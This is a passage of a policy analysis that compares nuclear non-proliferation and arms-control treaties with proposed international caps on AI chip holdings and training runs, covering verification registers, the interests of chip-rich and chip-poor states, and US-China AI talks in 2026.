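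The table sets each nuclear agreement beside the AI limit it most resembles.

| Nuclear agreement | What it limits | What it leaves in place | Nearest AI limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | New nuclear-weapon states | Five states' arsenals, which may grow | Chip sales only to approved states; in part, a freeze |
| Test ban | All nuclear explosions | Arsenals, test data and simulations | Run cap of 10^24 FLOP |
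| 150-kiloton limit | The largest tests | Smaller tests and arsenals | Run cap near today's largest runs |
| Fissile material cut-off | New bomb material | Existing material | Production cap |
| SALT I | New missile launchers | Unequal numbers of launchers | Freeze |
| START and New START | Deployed warheads | The same maximum for both | Equal ceiling |

A chip freeze has an advantage over the NPT, which requires nothing measurable of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. The freeze would stop growth in American chip holdings, which is by far the largest. In that sense it is closer to what India asked for in 1967 than to the NPT. India proposed another nuclear freeze in 1982, according to Singh.

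India would probably not want a freeze on chips, because chips are useful civilian goods and it wants more of its own. By contrast, it saw other countries' nuclear weapons mainly as a threat, which a freeze would have kept from growing, and Trivedi said that states without the weapons wished to remain without them. If India's government came to see large stocks of American and Chinese chips chiefly as a danger, its old arguments would support a freeze fairly well.

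A chip freeze is also harsher than the NPT in one respect, because it restricts civilian uses. Under Article IV, a country can have as many power reactors as it can afford if inspectors can check them. A chip freeze has no such exception, because the same chip can be used to train a dangerous model or read X-rays. Trivedi said India supported spreading peaceful nuclear technology as much as it opposed spreading weapons. A cap on training runs fits that distinction better, since it leaves most civilian uses of chips alone.

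A low run cap would blur the distinction again. The NPT bars states without nuclear weapons from carrying out even peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers once hoped to use to dig canals and mines. Article V instead promises these states the benefits of such explosions at a low price. Trivedi objected that this would give the nuclear powers a commercial monopoly. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, an Indian company that wanted to train a large medical model would have to rent an older American or Chinese one, with no treaty guarantee of a low price.

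The two privileged groups also overlap, because the United States and China are both nuclear-weapon states under the NPT and both would lead any AI agreement. China could complain about American chips, but it would have trouble repeating India's charge of nuclear apartheid, which was aimed partly at China. Indian diplomats would notice that the MIRI draft gives the first two seats on its council to the United States and China, two of the five states they have criticised since 1968.

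A cap on training runs would set the same limit for every state, which is the strongest reason to think it would avoid the resentment caused by limits that leave stockpiles in place. The nuclear test ban is evidence against this. It also applied the same rule to every state, but India objected because the states bound by it were in unequal positions. Equal treatment still had some effect, since most states without nuclear weapons supported the ban.

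A freeze on chip holdings would repeat the NPT grievance more closely than a cap on training runs would. Its text would set out the unequal numbers, with the United States holding about 360 chips for every one in India's public programme. A run cap would create a weaker and less visible form of the same grievance, through features such as the clause on existing models and the lack of a limit on chip stocks. With a cap at 10^24 FLOP, that grievance could be nearly as serious as India's objection to the test ban. With a cap near today's largest runs, it would be much milder, because the chip-poor states would still have room to grow.

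### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, deliberately modeled on the NPT, that would build on American export controls. Each country would regulate its largest training runs, and an international AI agency would check that its rules met a common standard. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that passed this check. This restriction follows the part of Article III that forbids NPT members to supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can monitor it.

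Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, expects this to take years. Governments would first give each advanced chip a unique number and record its owner in a register. They would then audit suppliers at random and require security features in the chips, such as a way to verify their location. They would withhold chips from countries outside the scheme only in the last stage. Belfield wants to limit the scheme to the most advanced chips, which he and his co-authors estimate make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

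He thinks the method could work better for chips than for uranium. Several steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips are also hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them uncompetitive, so a buyer that lost access to new chips would quickly fall behind.

Belfield concedes that critics could attack the agreement, like the NPT, for creating an "unfair divide" between states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. He expects that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would resent losing access to chips. He replies that export controls already divide the world, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way in.

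That is a real improvement on the NPT, which recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India can never meet that condition, but the Emirates could qualify under the chip agreement by passing a law. An approved country could then import as many chips as it could pay for, so the agreement doesn't cap holdings.

The reply is most convincing for China, which already faces strict controls. It is less convincing for India and Brazil, because the tiered American limits that covered them ended in May 2025, so the agreement would impose a new condition on them. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. Countries that make or own most of the chips would then decide whether the others deserved to buy them.

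The hierarchy would be harder to defy than the nuclear one. After India's 1974 test, the main exporters of nuclear technology tightened their rules, but India still tested a range of weapons 24 years later. A country that lost its supply of AI chips would have far less time, because its existing chips would age quickly.

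## Which designs could chip-rich and chip-poor states both accept?

Chip-rich and chip-poor states are more likely to agree on a training-run cap set near the size of today's largest runs than on any other design, especially if states that join also get a guaranteed supply of chips. Most chip-poor governments would probably prefer it to no agreement. The United States probably wouldn't, unless it became much more worried about a catastrophe.

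### The rankings side by side

The table combines the inferred rankings from the earlier sections, with 1 as the best option and 5 as the worst. A group prefers a cap to no treaty if the cap's rank number is lower than the one under "No agreement". The equal ceiling is 2.0 million chips, the moderate run cap is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the very low run cap is 10^24 FLOP. The table counts the Netherlands as a chip supplier.

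| Group | No agreement | Freeze | Equal ceiling | Moderate run cap | Very low run cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| China | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Europe | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Chip-supplying states | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Gulf buyers | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| India | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| States with almost no chips | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Every group ranks the moderate run cap first or second. But the United States, the chip-supplying states and the Gulf buyers would prefer no agreement, and the first two own or make most of the world's chips. The choice is close for the Gulf buyers because the cap would barely affect their data centres for some years.

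MIRI proposes a very low cap on training runs, but no group prefers it to no agreement. The same is true of the freeze, unless China expects the American lead in chips to widen, in which case China would prefer the freeze.

Some of these ranks depend on the numbers chosen. China's first choice would be a ceiling above what it plans to own, and the Gulf's would be a ceiling high enough for the Abu Dhabi campus. The ranks also don't show how much a state would lose. Washington would lose some of its lead in models under its second choice, but would have to switch off most of its chips under its fifth.

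### If governments feared a catastrophe

A government that expected the largest training runs to end in disaster would care most about how large a run each option allows. The next table gives the largest run that one state could complete in 90 days if it pooled all its chips.

| Option | Largest 90-day run |
|---|---|
| Very low run cap | 10^24 FLOP |
| Moderate run cap | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Equal ceiling | 6 × 10^27 FLOP |
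| Freeze | 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP |
| No agreement, after one year | 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP |

Governments that judged only by this measure would all rank the options in the same order, however many chips they had. The very low run cap would move from near the bottom to the top, and having no agreement would come last.

Most governments would weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the burden of a cap on training runs. Suppose a government thinks a catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as living under the cap. It should accept the cap if doing so lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. If it also thinks there is an even chance that a rival will cheat and make the cap useless, the cap would have to lower the probability by more than 4 points when the rival complies. So a government can be quite worried about catastrophe and still refuse a cap it can't verify.

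The moderate run cap is less attractive on this view, because models trained under it would keep getting more capable as algorithms improved. A frightened government might therefore consider it too weak, even though most states could accept it.

Fear can also make a government less willing to accept limits. A government that mainly fears its rival's AI has a reason to train larger models, at least until it believes that its own could be just as dangerous. After the November summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

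### Why a run cap needs a register of chips

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are to enforce either a holdings cap or a run cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification of a run cap into three steps. Inspectors first locate the AI hardware, then set aside sites too small for a large run, and finally check that the other sites aren't carrying one out.

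Inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Later, chips might report their location by answering signals from servers in known places, since a quick reply means the chip is nearby. However, an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the reply. Exempting small sites would be risky, because several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together.

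The lower the cap, the more complete the register has to be. On the earlier assumptions, one H100-equivalent performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A state would need about 40,000 hidden chips to break a moderate cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP within a year, so the register would only have to cover large stocks. It would need only about 80 to break a very low cap of 10^24 FLOP in the same time, so the register would have to cover almost every chip.

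Even the moderate cap would fail if China's smuggled chips stayed hidden. The central estimate is that China has 660,000 of them, enough to complete a training run at the cap in about three weeks.

Scher and colleagues propose that members' intelligence and police agencies look for chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Tracking only new chips would not be enough either. If 1% of the 20 million chips in the earlier example were missing from the register, those 200,000 could complete a run at the moderate cap in about ten weeks. The scheme would also keep foreign inspectors in data centres for long periods, and they might learn commercial and military secrets there.

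Inspectors enforcing a run cap must then check what the chips are doing. Data centres could keep logs of their work, and inspectors could repeat a sample of it at a site both sides trust. Another method limits how much data can enter or leave a small group of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips are well connected to each other but have only enough outside bandwidth to answer users. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, whereas most of the methods they survey need years of research.

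The bandwidth limit works much better with a moderate cap on training compute than with a low one. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need about 300 years to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but under eight months to reach 10^24.

Once the register exists, a holdings cap needs only a limit for each state and a rule for deciding which state each chip counts toward. A chip-rich state might resist the register for that reason. India or Brazil could find it attractive, because official figures on each state's holdings would strengthen a later demand for a fairer division.

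### A run cap with unlimited holdings

The simplest combined design would cap training runs at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and require every large stock of chips to be registered, without limiting its size. This is close to the MIRI scheme, but with a training limit 500 times higher.

Under a shared limit on training runs, European and Indian developers would gain time to catch up, China could train models as large as America's, and American firms would keep their chips. The United States would still refuse at present. China might also refuse to register smuggled chips unless the United States promised to let it keep them.

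The main weakness is that a state could leave the agreement and start a forbidden run soon afterwards. In principle, the whole American stock of chips could complete a run at the cap in one day, and China's could do it in a week. Nobody can pool a country's chips that completely, but the real delay might still be only weeks or months. Scher and colleagues note that if states dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal lets states keep the chips because existing AI is useful, and they hope that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules will be enough. Limits on bandwidth would help, since a state would have to rewire its data centres before a large run and inspectors would probably notice.

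### A freeze with room for small holders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, treated large and small users differently. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years. Rich countries largely stopped using CFCs by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010.

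In 1990 the parties added a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to the fund.

A similar chip treaty would freeze the largest holders and let everyone else grow until a later date or up to a certain level. India, Brazil, the Gulf states and the poorest countries would do better than under an ordinary freeze. Europe would too, if it counted as a small holder.

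The difficulty is deciding which states count as small holders. In the earlier example, the world has about 2.4 chips per thousand people. The United States has about 42 and China 1.4. The UAE would have about 8 if G42 bought all the chips in its 2025 licence. If the threshold were the world average, China would count as a small holder and could grow to 3.4 million chips, while the UAE, with those chips, would be over the limit. Washington would be very unlikely to accept a freeze that let China add chips.

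The treaty could instead freeze the holdings of every state with more than 1.5 million chips. That would stop both the United States and China from adding chips and leave the Gulf some room to grow. China would have reason to refuse if it expected to make advanced chips in large numbers after 2030. The United States would dislike this version less, but it would still rather have no agreement.

A fund to buy chips for poor countries would be the easy part of a deal. Buying 1,000 chips for each of 50 countries would cost about $1.6 billion at 2025 prices, not counting buildings and electricity. That is less than 0.2% of the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies are spending on chips.

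The ozone precedent is weakened by two differences from a chip freeze. Every country's limit eventually fell to zero, so the extra time for poor countries only delayed equality. A chip freeze has no such end point unless the treaty adds one. Industry also found substitutes for most uses of CFCs, but nobody has a comparable substitute for AI chips.

Cheating on the CFC ban was also easier to detect. In 2018 scientists reported from air measurements that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and others later used such measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Hidden chips can't be detected this way. Companies from states whose chip holdings were frozen could also build data centres in states still below their limits, unless the treaty counted chips by owner.

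Like any freeze, this one would need a run cap beside it to reduce the danger much.

### Trading a run cap for chips

The United States could offer to relax its export controls if China accepted a cap on training runs. Chinese developers would gain most, because American rules now threaten their access to both rented foreign data centres and smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%.

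Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing. Companies in that position might willingly accept a cap they can't currently reach. Nvidia would gain too, since it could sell to China again.

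American politics, however, is moving toward tighter chip controls. White House adviser Kevin Hassett said in late November that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Republican Representative Michael McCaul expects bipartisan support for chip export legislation in the next Congress. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* reports both remarks. If Congress wrote the controls into law, a president couldn't trade them away without its approval.

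Washington has also given up some of its bargaining leverage. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It attached conditions to H200 sales but apparently didn't ask China to limit its training runs.

The exchange could fail if China collected the chips and then left the agreement. Delivering the chips in instalments would reduce that risk. If China bought a million chips a year and each lasted four years, its stock of imported chips would level off at 4 million, then shrink by a million a year if sales stopped.

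The notes to the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advise more caution with chipmaking machines than with chips, because a state could join, build its own chip industry, then withdraw and keep producing chips for years. Chips are therefore the safer offer for the United States to make, but China's restraint in buying H200s suggests that its leaders may want machines more.

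### Guaranteed computing for members

The MIRI draft would let members buy chips that outsiders couldn't, and Scher and colleagues suggest access to AI infrastructure as a reason to join. Permission to buy is of little use to a state without money. A stronger version would guarantee each member a minimum amount of computing, either as chips within its borders or as reserved time in other countries' data centres.

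Even 1% of the stock in the earlier example, or 200,000 chips, would be five times the size of India's public programme. India, Brazil and states with almost no chips would gain most from such a guarantee. It would also address their complaint that access alone isn't enough, provided they could run some of the chips themselves. Cloud companies would object unless somebody paid them, and Washington might not want to supply states close to China.

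India already seems willing to follow some American rules on chips. In November it joined the United States and eight others, including the UAE, Qatar, Japan and South Korea, in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to work together against theft and smuggling. The reported terms include no guaranteed amount of computing for India. China's Foreign Ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI. A guarantee of computing limited to American partners would therefore be hard to combine with a treaty that includes China.

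If chips became scarce or relations worsened, the supplier could also break its promise by delaying delivery or cutting off remote access. Oracle, for example, cancelled its lease to Tencent after American officials objected. A member state is less vulnerable if the chips are on its own territory, at least until they need replacing.

### Review dates

A review date lets a state accept a limit that it would refuse if the limit were permanent. China could tolerate a freeze that ended around 2030. India's anger at the indefinite extension of the NPT is a warning against making inequality permanent. The MIRI draft agreement would let members change the training thresholds after it takes effect.

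The members would disagree about whether to raise or lower the caps. To hold the capability of new models roughly constant while algorithms improved threefold a year, they would have to cut the cap to a third of its level each year. The moderate cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would then fall to the very low cap of 10^24 in less than six years. Companies would ask for higher caps as chips became cheaper and more plentiful.

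Much depends on what happens if the review ends without agreement. If the cap lapses, the state with the most chips gains, because it can start a larger run sooner than anyone else. It could use the threat of a lapse to get a higher limit. If the old cap stays, better algorithms slowly weaken it. If the cap automatically drops to a lower level, the leading laboratories would lobby hard against signing.

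The Montreal Protocol lets its parties tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of rich countries and a majority of poor ones, and the tighter limits also bind those who voted against them. Chip-poor states would like that rule, but the United States and China would probably insist on a veto. The MIRI draft comes close to giving them one through their council seats.

### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

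The US-China talks are about risks and emergencies, and no published outcome limits chips or training runs. On 25 and 26 September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence".

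*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Export controls are the subject China would most likely raise in exchange for a cap, but the American side had kept them out of the preparatory talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

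By mid-November the channel still wasn't working, and senior officials were contacting each other directly, according to VOA. President Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, he said afterwards that they both thought some minimal safeguards would be positive but hadn't discussed definitions. President Putin, who also attended the talks, described a general agreement among the three leaders to watch for security threats from AI.

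The most specific result from Shenzhen was the understanding that people must take part in major military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. If the two sides can't yet say how they would verify it, they are a long way from a register of each other's chips.

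The incident channel could still be a first step. Scher and colleagues propose to reach their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least a day's notice before launching long-range missiles, including in tests. The channel could carry similar notices of very large training runs without committing either side to a limit. Nobody appears to have officially proposed this.

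China also seems keen to avoid a break with America over the new American chip rules. On 24 November it extended its pause on export restrictions for gallium and other minerals used in chips. A researcher at its Commerce Ministry said Beijing was being patient but had "many options", according to The Straits Times.

Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at Trump's resort in Doral, near Miami. Menéndez reported in *Cumbre del G20 en Doral* on 20 November that Washington had announced Xi's attendance but Beijing hadn't confirmed it.

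The summit's official agenda leaves little room to discuss either cap. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* says the American hosts want to discuss using AI to raise productivity, and give less attention to restrictive safety rules. According to the article, India will probably argue that the Global South should have access to computing and leading models. South Africa, which hosted the summit in 2025, isn't invited.
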